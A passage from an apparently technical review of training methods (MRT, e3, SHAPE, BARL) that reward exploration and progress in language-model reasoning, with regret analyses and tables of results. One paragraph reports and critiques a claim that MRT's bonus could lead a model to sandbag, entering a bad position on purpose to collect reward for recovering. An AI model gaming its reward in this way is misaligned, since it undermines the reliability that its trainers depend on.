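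Suppose this arm has averaged 0.3 over its first two pulls and the only other arm keeps averaging 1.0. Under UCB, the neglected arm's score rises while the other arm's bonus shrinks, so UCB tries the neglected arm again at around step 150. This would correct the mistake if the first two pulls had been unlucky. Under the learned formula, the neglected arm's score stays at 0.67, so the model will never return to it unless the other arm's average falls below 0.67.

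The model didn't follow its own formula exactly. In one example from Chen and colleagues, it used a constant of 1 and usually left out the square root, so an arm with two pulls got a bonus of 0.55 instead of 0.74. When its choice differed from the formula's, it picked the arm with the highest average reward more than 86 per cent of the time. A model trained on rewards of 0 or 1 learned a similar rule, with a bonus of $C/\sqrt N$.

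Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, late in a trial UCB itself mostly picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by doing the same. By step 50, 83 per cent of UCB's choices were greedy. Second, early in training the model's reasoning contained the correct formula but wrong arithmetic. The model then picked the wrong arm and got no reward, and training apparently discouraged use of the formula along with the arithmetic errors.

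The teacher was not a strong example of exploration either. Lattimore's guarantee of logarithmic regret applies to constants above about 1.4, but Chen and colleagues used 0.5 because it worked well in their training problems.

### Failure to explore, or a sensible policy for short trials

Chen and colleagues consider the learned greediness short-sighted, because an agent that drops an arm too soon will lose reward over a long run of pulls. But the models trained on trials of only 50 pulls, where dropping an arm after two poor results is often right.

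The table gives some support to the more charitable reading. Over 50 pulls, the greedy rule earned 0.91, the same as UCB, although it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its trials. Average reward at that length hardly distinguishes careful exploration from careless exploration, so training on it does little to encourage careful exploration. Discounting shortened the horizon further for the models trained on raw or regret-shaped reward. Each pull counted 0.95 times as much as the one before, so a reward 50 pulls ahead counted about 8 per cent as much as an immediate one.

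Lattimore's analysis shows how much the length of the trial should matter. For normally distributed rewards, a near-optimal bonus for an arm is roughly

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log\beta}, \qquad \beta\approx\frac{m}{4(\log m)^{3/2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the remaining uncertainty about the arm's average and $m$ is the number of pulls left (the approximation holds when $m$ is fairly large). For an arm pulled twice, this gives about 0.67 with 48 pulls left and 1.25 with 250 left. The bonus the model actually used in the printed example, 0.55, is not far from what a trial of 50 pulls calls for. It is much too small for one of 300.

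The learned rule resembles the Gittins index, which also depends only on an arm's own record and permanently abandons some good arms.

This defence fits the models trained on reward better than the model trained to match UCB. That model got credit only for agreeing with UCB at each step, regardless of later pulls, so its greediness can't be a learned response to short trials. It is better described as a failed copy of UCB that did no harm at these lengths. Average reward still had some influence, because Chen and colleagues kept the saved version of each model with the lowest regret. The reward-trained models earned 0.81 and 0.84 over 50 pulls, less than the greedy rule, so they hadn't found the best policy even for short trials. When the researchers made the rewards noisier without widening the gaps between the arms, the greedy habits led to poor performance.

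Varying the length of the training trials could separate the two readings. One experiment would train copies of one model on total undiscounted reward, each in trials of 50, 300 or 1,000 pulls. Unlike Chen and colleagues' prompt, its prompt would state how many pulls remain. The experiment would then test every copy at all three lengths against Lattimore's near-optimal rule. If greediness is a sensible response to short trials, the copy trained on 1,000 pulls should return to neglected arms and come close to that rule in trials of that length. If it still drops good arms and falls well short, the training method is failing to teach exploration.

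A check that takes less compute would show a single trained model the same record of pulls many times, varying only the stated number of pulls left from 5 to 500, and count how often the model picks the arm with two pulls. A model that has learned when exploring is worthwhile should pick that arm more often when more pulls remain.

Either version needs more than 64 trials, because reliably distinguishing a 3 per cent failure rate from an 8 per cent one takes about 360 trials per model. At 1,000 pulls per trial and a few hundred tokens per pull, testing each model would take around 100 million tokens.

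## One reasoning trace treated as many episodes: regret over tokens, 2025 and 2026

A bandit gives a reward after every pull, but a language model solving a mathematics problem usually gets none until it has finished. The reasoning models of 2025 write a long trace, in which they try an approach, check it, drop it and try another, before they state an answer, and training typically rewards only the answer. One trace often holds several attempts at the same problem, much like a trial of several episodes. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method, MRT, on this similarity. It treats the problem as the task, the trace as the trial, and each stretch of reasoning inside the trace as an episode.

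### One reward for thousands of tokens

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a trace as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward is zero until the end, when a checker compares the answer with the known solution.

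Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to train on this outcome reward. It samples a group of $G$ traces for one problem and compares each trace's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive $\hat A_i$ makes every token in the trace more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. If one trace in a group of four is right, it scores about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. The update makes the whole correct trace more likely, including any wrong turns and needless checking. If all four fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

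Qu and colleagues object to this for two reasons. On easy problems, a model loses no reward by writing far more than it needs to. On hard problems, a failed trace that was close to the solution gets the same reward as one that was wrong from the start.

### Regret measured inside a trace

To measure how well a trace is going before it ends, Qu and colleagues cut it off after some episode, add a note that time is up and that the model should answer from what it already has, and sample several answers. The share of correct answers estimates forced-answer accuracy (this report's term), written $\Phi_j$ for the cut after episode $j$. The interrupted model uses the same weights as the model that wrote the trace, but it is formally a second policy because its rule is to answer now instead of to keep thinking.

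Cumulative regret then compares $\Phi_j$ with the best accuracy $\Phi^*_j$ that any version of the model could reach within the same number of episodes:

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(\Phi^*_j-\Phi_j\big)\Big].$$

A model has low regret if it could give a good answer early and its answers keep improving as it goes on. Qu and colleagues wanted low regret because it doesn't depend on a token limit. A model trained only to be right after 16,000 tokens may not have a useful answer if a user stops it after 8,000.

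### Long traces that stop improving

Qu and colleagues first applied this measurement to a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger reasoning model, R1, by training it on R1's output. They took 40 olympiad-style problems of medium difficulty from Omni-MATH and sampled four traces for each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A new episode began wherever a step opened with a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But hold on", as long as the current episode had at least three steps. After every fifth episode, they interrupted the trace and sampled eight answers, which they scored individually and by majority vote.

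On traces with 6 to 10 episodes in total, accuracy rose steadily with each stretch of reasoning. On traces with 41 to 45 episodes, it stalled and sometimes fell. For those long traces, stopping early, sampling several answers and taking the most common one worked better than letting the model continue reasoning. The model didn't work out several answers and compare them within a single trace, though a model could do so.

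The stall is partly a selection effect. A model writes 40 episodes when it hasn't settled on an answer, so the long traces come disproportionately from problems it can't solve. The length groups are also small, since only 160 traces were divided among them. But selection can't explain the majority-voting result, because the votes and the continued reasoning started from the same traces.

The long traces also did worse than a sister model that answers without a long reasoning phase. That comparison means less, because Qu and colleagues scored the sister model by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, and a user would still have to know which answer was right.

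Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think*, found a similar pattern in a larger test of much smaller models. They ran two models with 1.5 billion parameters on all 4,428 Omni-MATH problems and cut their traces at up to 30 points. Accuracy peaked after about 16 to 20 episodes and then declined. Longer chains helped on the hardest problems, but on the easiest ones accuracy had already fallen by more than 5 per cent at 20 episodes.

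### Paying for progress

Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can train on regret directly because the best achievable accuracy $\Phi^*_j$ is unknown. They reward progress instead, which is the change in forced-answer accuracy that an episode brings about:

$$r^{\text{prg}}_j=\Phi_j-\Phi_{j-1}.$$

An episode that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.5 earns a progress reward of 0.3. An episode that only rules out a bad approach, without giving an answer, also earns a reward if the model is then more likely to answer correctly when interrupted. MRT multiplies the progress reward by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the outcome reward.

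The supervised version builds on STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces:

1. Sample a trace for each training problem and split it into episodes.
2. Estimate forced-answer accuracy after every episode, using 20 sampled answers each time.
3. Keep the trace up to the point where total progress is highest, and throw the rest away.
4. Sample a correct answer from that point, add it, and fine-tune the model on the result.
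5. Repeat with the updated model.

If accuracy after four successive episodes is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the model trains on the first three episodes followed by a correct answer. Training on examples that stop when accuracy is highest should by itself shorten the model's traces.

The reinforcement learning version works differently:

1. Sample a trace from a slightly older copy of the model and cut it after a random number of episodes.
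2. From that prefix, let the current model finish its reasoning several times.
3. Also from that prefix, force several immediate answers, to estimate the accuracy already reached.
4. Give each finished trace its outcome reward plus $\alpha$ times the progress since the cut, and update the model with GRPO.

### Equal progress, unequal regret

Two traces can make the same total progress but have different regret. Suppose their forced-answer accuracies at three successive points are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9. Total progress is 0.8 for both, because the intermediate values cancel when the successive changes are added up. Measured against an oracle that is always right, the first trace has a regret of $0.9+0.5+0.1=1.5$ and the second $0.9+0.9+0.1=1.9$. A user who interrupts halfway would much prefer the first trace.

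The difference lies in how much weight early gains get. The sum of the accuracies can be rewritten as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\Phi_j=k\,\Phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(k-j)\,(\Phi_j-\Phi_{j-1}).$$

A gain in the first episode after the start counts $k-1$ times, because it improves the result at every later interruption, and a gain in the last episode counts once. Total progress, by contrast, counts every gain once.

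This also undercuts the reason for using a surrogate. The best achievable accuracy $\Phi^*_j$ is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the policy in training, so it drops out for the same reason as in bandits. Maximising the sum of the $\Phi_j$ therefore minimises regret, even without knowing $\Phi^*_j$. The estimates of $\Phi_j$ would come from the forced answers that MRT already samples. The number of episodes has to stay fixed, because otherwise a model that has reached an accuracy of 0.9 could add another 0.9 to the sum by padding its trace with one more episode. A trace that stops early could keep its last accuracy for the remaining episodes.

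Rewarding the accuracy after every episode would be close to the objective of RL², which is the total reward over the trial. Under that objective, an episode that earns little is still worthwhile if it raises later rewards by more. Duan and colleagues' agents searched a maze in the first episode and took a shorter route in the second, and their bandit networks came close to the Gittins index. Qu and colleagues are therefore wrong to call RL² "only exploitation" because it rewards every episode, in contrast to E-RL², which they call "only exploration" because it withholds reward from the early ones. RL² does have trouble in training when exploring lowers immediate reward and the network can't yet use what it finds, but its objective still favours exploration.

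Rewards that cancel in this way are known in reinforcement learning theory as potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. The trainer assigns every state a number, its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it. They proved that these rewards don't change which policy is best. They can speed up learning, since the agent gets earlier feedback on its progress. With forced-answer accuracy as the potential, total progress is the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. The initial accuracy is fixed for a given model and problem, and the final accuracy is roughly the chance of earning the outcome reward. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SHAPE* that maximising the sum of MRT's progress rewards amounts to optimising the final outcome relative to the starting point.

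*Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, gives up this neutrality. Any attempt that passes the final check still scores higher than any that fails, but failed attempts score higher the closer they came to passing. The model can therefore learn which attempt was most promising even when every attempt in a group fails.

### What prefixes from an older policy change

The cancellation assumes that one policy writes the whole trace and that every episode gets credit for everything that follows it. MRT's formal objective breaks the chain. The text before each episode comes from an older copy of the model, and the current model writes only the episode itself:

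$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,z)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j}\big(\Phi(c_{j-1},z_j)-\Phi(c_{j-1})\big)\Big],\qquad c_{j-1}\sim\pi_{\text{old}},\; z_j\sim\pi,$$

where $c_{j-1}$ is the prefix and $z_j$ the new episode. The next term starts from another prefix by the old model, so what $z_j$ makes possible later on doesn't appear in the bonus. Each episode earns only the progress it achieves immediately.

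This makes the bonus short-sighted. Suppose the forced-answer accuracy is 0.1 and the model can either guess at a method, which raises accuracy to 0.4 but allows no further improvement, or work through a small case, which leaves accuracy at 0.1 but lets the next episode raise it to 0.9. The progress reward for the first step is 0.3 for the guess and 0 for the small case. First-Explore's explore policy has a related weakness, but MRT also has an outcome reward, which favors the small case. Counting both rewards, the guess is worth $0.4+0.3\alpha$ and the small case 0.9, so the small case wins unless $\alpha$ is above about 1.67.

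The algorithm that Qu and colleagues actually ran avoids most of this, because the current model writes everything after the cut and not just one episode. Ai and colleagues summarise the resulting score for a continuation as

$$R+\alpha\,(R-\Phi),$$

where $R$ is 1 or 0 for the final answer and $\Phi$ is the forced-answer accuracy at the cut. With $\alpha=0.3$, a correct continuation scores 1.27 if accuracy at the cut was 0.1 and 1.03 if it was 0.9. A wrong one scores −0.03 and −0.27. Losing an answer that was nearly in hand costs the most.

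In this form, $\Phi$ is the same for every continuation of a given prefix, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of a policy-gradient update, though it can make the update less noisy. On average, this leaves ordinary outcome reward, scaled up by $1+\alpha$ and applied to traces that resume from a random point in an older trace. The bonus is also the same for any two failed continuations of the same prefix. Any gain over GRPO would then have to come from less noise, from practice at continuing half-finished reasoning, or from the immediate answers, which Qu and colleagues normalise together with the continuations. If the update covers those answers too, it trains the model to answer well from incomplete reasoning.

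### Results at the training budget

For the reinforcement learning version, Qu and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview had already had long outcome-reward training, so they trained it on only 919 further problems, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. They trained the other, a small distilled DeepSeek-R1, on 4,000 problems from a broader collection. Both had a limit of 16,384 tokens. The scores below are percentages averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, with 20 attempts at each problem.

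| Model | Before this training | Outcome reward (GRPO) | Length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | not reported | 47.1 |

MRT beat outcome reward by 0.9 points on one model (a gain of 1.4 against 0.5) and by 1.1 on the other (2.2 against 1.1). Qu and colleagues describe MRT's gains as two to three times as large, but ratios of such small numbers are unstable. If outcome reward had gained 1.0 point on the first model, the ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 2.8.

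The five sets also count equally, although MATH500 has 500 problems and the 2024 AIME has 30. For DeepScaleR, MRT led outcome reward by 2.7 points on the 2024 AIME and by 0.2 on MATH500, but trailed it by 0.5 on another set, MinervaMATH. Even with 20 attempts per problem, chance can shift a score on 30 problems by a point or two. Qu and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and systematic, and MRT is ahead of outcome reward in nine of the ten comparisons, but the gain is small.

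Further training with a length penalty, which reduced the reward for long traces, lowered DeepScaleR's score on the 2025 AIME from 36.7 to 30.3. A penalty on every token also discourages the long searches that hard problems need.

Savings in tokens were larger. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled R1 model needed about a fifth as many tokens after MRT as before it to reach the same accuracy, and on MATH500 about a quarter. MRT was 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as training with outcome reward. These figures come from majority votes over growing numbers of traces, so they count the tokens in all the traces, not the length of each one. Traces averaged about 5,000 tokens during training under either method, and MRT's were slightly shorter.

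Qu and colleagues also tried a stricter format, in which the model writes a full solution, identifies the step where it went wrong and tries again from there. Llama models couldn't do this reliably, so the researchers first trained them on examples of backtracking, using supervised learning. The three-billion-parameter MRT model then needed 1.6 times fewer tokens than one trained on outcome reward. At eight billion parameters, the supervised version of MRT was over 30 per cent more efficient than RISE, an earlier method that teaches models to revise their answers.

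### Past the training budget

The stronger promise of MRT is that a model which learns to make steady progress will keep improving when it gets more tokens than it had in training. Qu and colleagues tested this at up to 32,768 tokens, using a method from earlier work. Whenever the model tried to stop, they added "Wait" or a similar phrase to make it continue, up to eight times. For each token budget, they calculated normalised regret, the average gap to perfect accuracy over all budgets up to that one. MRT had the lowest normalised regret at every budget on the 2025 AIME.

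Because normalised regret is a running average, an early lead carries over. Suppose one model averages 0.3 accuracy at budgets below 16,000 tokens and another averages 0.2, and both then have an accuracy of 0.4 at every budget from 16,000 to 32,000. At 32,000 tokens the first model still has the lower normalised regret, 0.65 against 0.70, even though it gained no more than the second did from the extra tokens.

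The plain accuracy figures are less favourable to the claim that MRT makes better use of extra tokens. In the reinforcement learning experiment, MRT started higher, and all the methods then improved or declined about equally as the number of forced extensions increased. The supervised version did better than its rivals with two, four or six extensions and dipped at eight, while the model trained by plain STaR got steadily worse. So there is some evidence for the claim in the supervised version, but hardly any in the reinforcement learning version, which produced the headline scores.

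DeepScaleR's developers first trained it with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000. Qu and colleagues also found that the model saved at the end of the 8,000-token phase had lower normalised regret than the final model at nearly every budget. A tight limit that grows during training seems to encourage steady progress without a progress reward.

### e3: learning to go on searching

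Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with Qu's, took up that idea in *e3*. They observed that open reasoning models gain almost nothing on the 2025 AIME when their token limit rises from 16,000 to 32,000. They argue that most models never learned to use a long trace for searching, and they trained for that skill with ordinary outcome reward.

A simple model of a trace is a series of guesses, each independently wrong with probability $p$. If the model can check its guesses perfectly and stops at the first right one, it fails only when all $k$ guesses are wrong, which happens with probability $p^k$. With $p=0.8$, one guess succeeds 20 per cent of the time and ten guesses 89 per cent. Training can help by improving each guess, which lowers $p$, or by lengthening the search, which raises $k$. But if the model can't tell right guesses from wrong ones, raising $k$ gains little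 because the model won't know when to stop.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. The other task was multiplying long numbers without a calculator, and the model was poor at checking its own work. After training on Countdown with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model kept improving at 8 to 16 times that limit. On multiplication, a 16-fold increase in tokens raised accuracy by at most 2 per cent. When the model was first fine-tuned on multiplication examples that contained checking, it wrote longer traces and used extra tokens better after reinforcement learning.

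Failed traces also matter for this. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a failed trace, including the one that ended it. In a model that can check itself, much of the probability taken from that last token moves to tokens that continue the trace, such as "Wait". The researchers compared normal GRPO with a version that learned only from successful traces. Without the failures, the model made fewer attempts per trace, its traces stopped getting longer, and its wording became less varied. Fine-tuning on successful traces, as STaR does, has the same limitation.

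The results depend on the token limit used in training. Training on easy problems with a limit of 4,000 gave the best results at 4,000 tokens but no gains between 8,000 and 32,000, because any trace that would have succeeded later counted as a failure. Starting with a limit of 16,000 made training noisy, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a limit of 8,000. Training on hard problems with a short limit worked worst. The model learned to commit to an answer early because long searches hit the limit before they could succeed. Norman and Clune's agents gave up exploring for much the same reason.

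The recipe therefore raises difficulty and length together. The e3 model, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000. The researchers choose the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens would multiply the current model's score by at most 1.2. The table gives pass@k, in per cent, on the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

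| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 | HMMT, one attempt | HMMT, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 65.2 | 22.2 | 54.9 |
| Nemotron-Reasoning-1.5B | 33.6 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
| e3 | 43.8 | 67.2 | 24.7 | 56.1 |

The e3 model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit. Adding "Wait" to other models' traces worked much less well. The e3 result is better evidence of learned searching than MRT's forced extensions, because e3 itself determined how long to continue.

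Setlur and colleagues read the best-of-32 column as a sign that training did more than make the model repeat its most likely good answers. But the gains there are only 2.0 and 1.2 points, compared with 8.3 for a single attempt on the AIME. Most of the benefit seems to be that the trained model finds in one trace what the original model would have found in several separate tries. Exploration moving inside the trace would explain these numbers, but better first guesses could too.

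The recipe also has a limit, because past a certain length the model repeated earlier passages instead of trying anything new. Setlur and colleagues suggest adding an explicit exploration bonus to overcome this. They regard their curriculum as closely related to dense rewards such as MRT's, since both reward different amounts of progress at different stages. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) introduced BARL, which instead builds exploration into the objective through a belief about the task.

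### Independent tests of MRT

*Learning to Think*, by Wang and colleagues, lists MRT among its baselines, but its scores for MRT and for outcome reward match those of Qu and colleagues to the decimal on all five benchmarks and both models. The scores appear to be copied, so they provide no evidence about whether MRT's gains hold up.

Ai and colleagues trained their own MRT models on a different set of problems to compare MRT with their method, SHAPE. The table gives average accuracy over the same five benchmarks, then average tokens per answer.

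| Model | Outcome reward (GRPO) | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

MRT was more accurate than outcome reward on one model and slightly less accurate on the other two. It saved tokens on all three, by 24, 22 and 14 per cent. The token saving in the original result has therefore held up, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful. Some of the saving came from less looping. On hard problems, the models trained on outcome reward often looped until they hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and MRT made this less common but did not eliminate it.

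SHAPE gives each segment a bonus of $\gamma_k\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k$, where $\Phi_k$ is the forced-answer accuracy before the segment, $\Phi_{k+1}$ is the accuracy after it, and $\gamma_k$ is a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Longer segments therefore need larger gains in accuracy to earn the same bonus. Ai and colleagues limit the forced answers to 16 tokens, and training with eight segments per trace takes only 1.17 times as long as training with one.

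SHAPE doesn't target regret either. For the two earlier traces, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, its bonuses total 0.66 and 0.70 if every segment is long enough to get the factor of 0.9. The second trace has higher regret but gets the larger total, because the length penalty grows with the accuracy already reached. Ai and colleagues intended this, since they want to reward breakthroughs from a poor position more than refinements of a good one.

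They also argue that MRT creates an incentive for "sandbagging". Its bonus is larger when accuracy at the starting point is low, so a model could in principle enter a bad position on purpose to earn more for recovering. As evidence, they show that the rate of accuracy drops between consecutive segments declined steadily under SHAPE but was more erratic under MRT, with spikes late in training. The incentive exists only if the segment that worsens the position gets credit for the later bonus. In Qu and colleagues' algorithm it doesn't, because an older copy of the model wrote the prefix and the update covers what comes after it. A model that is merely unsure would also show frequent drops, so the claim remains unproven.

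The simplest test of what the progress reward contributes would train one copy of a model with MRT as published and another on outcome reward alone, with both resuming from the same random prefixes. If the two end up with the same accuracy and trace lengths, MRT's gains come from the prefixes. A third copy, rewarded for forced-answer accuracy after each of a fixed number of episodes, would show whether training on regret itself makes a model more useful when stopped early.

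## Reasoning as acting in an unknown task: the Bayes-adaptive account, 2025 and 2026

A bandit player explores because it doesn't know the payoffs, but a language model working on a mathematics problem can read the whole problem, and the text determines the answer. So it isn't obvious why good reasoning should include trying an approach, dropping it and going back. MRT rewards progress but doesn't explain this. One answer, suggested in 2021 by work on generalisation in reinforcement learning, is that limited training leaves a model unsure about things it could in principle work out from what it sees.

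### Uncertainty when nothing is hidden

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. If it then reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was the worse choice in every training zoo.

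The map contains all the information the robot needs. But a limited number of training zoos doesn't settle how to read maps in general, so for this robot the otters might as well be out of sight. Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is whatever the agent hasn't learned. The training data $\mathcal D$ leave a belief $p(M\mid\mathcal D)$ over all the tasks that fit them. A test episode then works as if someone drew one of these tasks and didn't tell the agent which. If the prior is right, the expected test reward of a policy is

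$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{M\sim p(M\mid \mathcal D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected reward on task $M$. This is a Bayes-adaptive decision problem in which the uncertainty comes from too little training. Only one episode counts, so the agent has less reason to explore thoroughly than in a long trial.

One experiment tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the type of garment, loses 1 point for every wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned one fixed answer per picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two other agents did as well as DQN in training but scored better on new pictures. One tried labels in order from most to least likely, and the other guessed at random after its first mistake.

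Suppose the agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and guesses until it is right. If it works down the list, it makes $0.3\times1+0.1\times2=0.5$ wrong guesses on average. If it keeps repeating the first label, it never succeeds in 40 per cent of cases. An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by choosing each label at random with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label, and it makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. The best policy for an unfamiliar situation therefore usually needs memory, even when the task itself does not. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the agent should vary its choices only where it is unsure.

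Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP, on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and merges them into one. With 200 training levels, it beat the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, on new levels of three games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new levels than its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. LEEP's merged policy has no memory within an episode, so these results support accounting for uncertainty during training but provide no evidence about adapting partway through an episode. The evidence for adaptation comes from the clothing task, where the environment reports every mistake.

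### BARL: each candidate answer as a possible task

*Beyond Markovian*, by Shenao Zhang and colleagues, applies this to language models. A model that can't yet tell which of several answers is right faces several possible tasks, each with the same problem text but a different answer marked correct. BARL trains as follows:

1. Sample five traces for a problem and collect their final answers. Add the correct answer to the list.
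2. Cut each trace into steps of 128 tokens. After every step, compute how probable the model would make each candidate if it had to answer immediately.
3. For each candidate, calculate what the step would be worth if that candidate were correct.
4. Average these values, giving more weight to plausible candidates, and make steps with a high average more likely.

Let $p_i(t)$ be the forced-answer probability of candidate $i$ at the start of step $t$, and $p_i(T)$ the same at the end of the trace. One trace gives the estimates

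$$Q_i(t)=p_i(T)-p_i(t)+R,\qquad w_i(t)\;\propto\;p_i(t)\prod_{t'<t}e^{-\beta\,|r_{t'}-r_{i,t'}|}.$$

$Q_i$ is the value under candidate $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. $R$ is 1 if the trace's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For an earlier step $t'$, $r_{t'}$ is the progress towards the correct answer and $r_{i,t'}$ is the progress towards candidate $i$. A candidate loses weight when the two disagree, at a rate set by $\beta$, which was 1 in the mathematics experiments.

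Suppose A is the correct answer, and one step moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Progress towards A was −0.4 and progress towards B was +0.4, so B's weight is multiplied by $e^{-0.8}\approx0.45$. The weights come to about 0.18 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.24 for C. One continuation then recovers, ending with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the right answer. Another stays with B, ending with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 and the wrong answer. Under BARL, the first is worth 0.74 and the second 0.07. Counting only progress towards A and the outcome would give 1.8 and −0.05.

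BARL therefore still favours recovery here, though by a smaller margin, and it gives some credit to a trace that pursues a plausible wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues intend this, because they want the model to try plausible strategies as well as successful ones, but it weakens the signal about which strategy was right.

### Repeating a token three times

Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem. A small transformer reads a 0, 1 or 2 and has to write that token three times in a row within 29 steps, and the episode ends as soon as it succeeds. The model is trained only on prompts 0 and 1 and tested only on 2.

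The model trained with ordinary rewards quickly learned to write 000 and 111 but did poorly on the test prompt, 2. BARL, with $\beta$ set to infinity, rewards the model for writing any candidate triplet it hasn't already tried in the episode. The BARL model also did well on the test prompt, and learned faster when the researchers cut the candidates from all 27 triplets to 000, 111 and 222.

The test answer, 222, was on both lists of candidates, so BARL's training rewarded the model for writing it. The task also doesn't require adaptation, because 29 steps are exactly enough for one fixed sequence that contains all 27 triplets, and a model that recited it would succeed on every prompt. The experiment shows that a reward for untried options produces a systematic search, while plain reward produces recall. The experiment also depends on the episode ending at the right moment, because the model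 can safely keep trying triplets until something stops it.

### Accuracy, tokens and backtracking in mathematics

The main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Answers in training could be up to 1,024 tokens long. The progress baseline is a variant of MRT that needs less computation because it measures progress from the model's answer probabilities instead of sampling answers. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems and three training runs.

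| Model | Before this training | Outcome reward (GRPO) | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Distilled R1, 8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL includes a progress reward, so the difference between the last two columns is what averaging over candidates adds, 0.6 or 0.7 points. On the Qwen models, the progress reward alone gives well over half of the gain over GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with BARL than with GRPO on the two easier benchmarks and about a point better on the two harder ones. The standard deviations of these averages were between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so BARL's lead on that model could be due to chance.

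The token savings were much larger. BARL needed up to 39 per cent fewer tokens than the progress baseline and up to 50 per cent fewer than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues measured this mainly on the smallest model, by letting it give one to six answers per problem and plotting the chance that at least one was right against the total number of tokens across those answers.

Zhang and colleagues also searched the answers for phrases typical of backtracking, which they call self-reflection. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model used such phrases more often than the BARL model but was far less accurate, so how often a model uses them is a poor guide to how well it explores. For most models, answers got shorter during training, whatever the method. But when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that rarely backtracked at first was trained with BARL, its answers shrank and then grew again. Zhang and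 colleagues attribute this to the model joining several plausible strategies in one trace.

### What the search-tree theorem assumes

To support BARL, Zhang and colleagues prove that an adaptive policy can earn exponentially more than the best fixed policy, which depends only on the current state. The proof uses a tree in which every node branches left or right. One leaf, chosen uniformly at random, holds a reward of 1, and the agent can return to the root from any leaf. A fixed policy earns 1/4 in their example with four leaves, and $1/2^{d-1}$ in a tree with $d$ levels. The adaptive policy tries the leaves one at a time without repeating any, so it always finds the reward and earns 1.

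The gap is large partly because the theorem doesn't discount reward or penalize extra steps. With ten binary choices between root and leaf, there are 1,024 leaves, and the adaptive policy visits about 512 of them on average before it finds the reward. If the agent has time for only 16 visits, its chance of success is 1.6 per cent.

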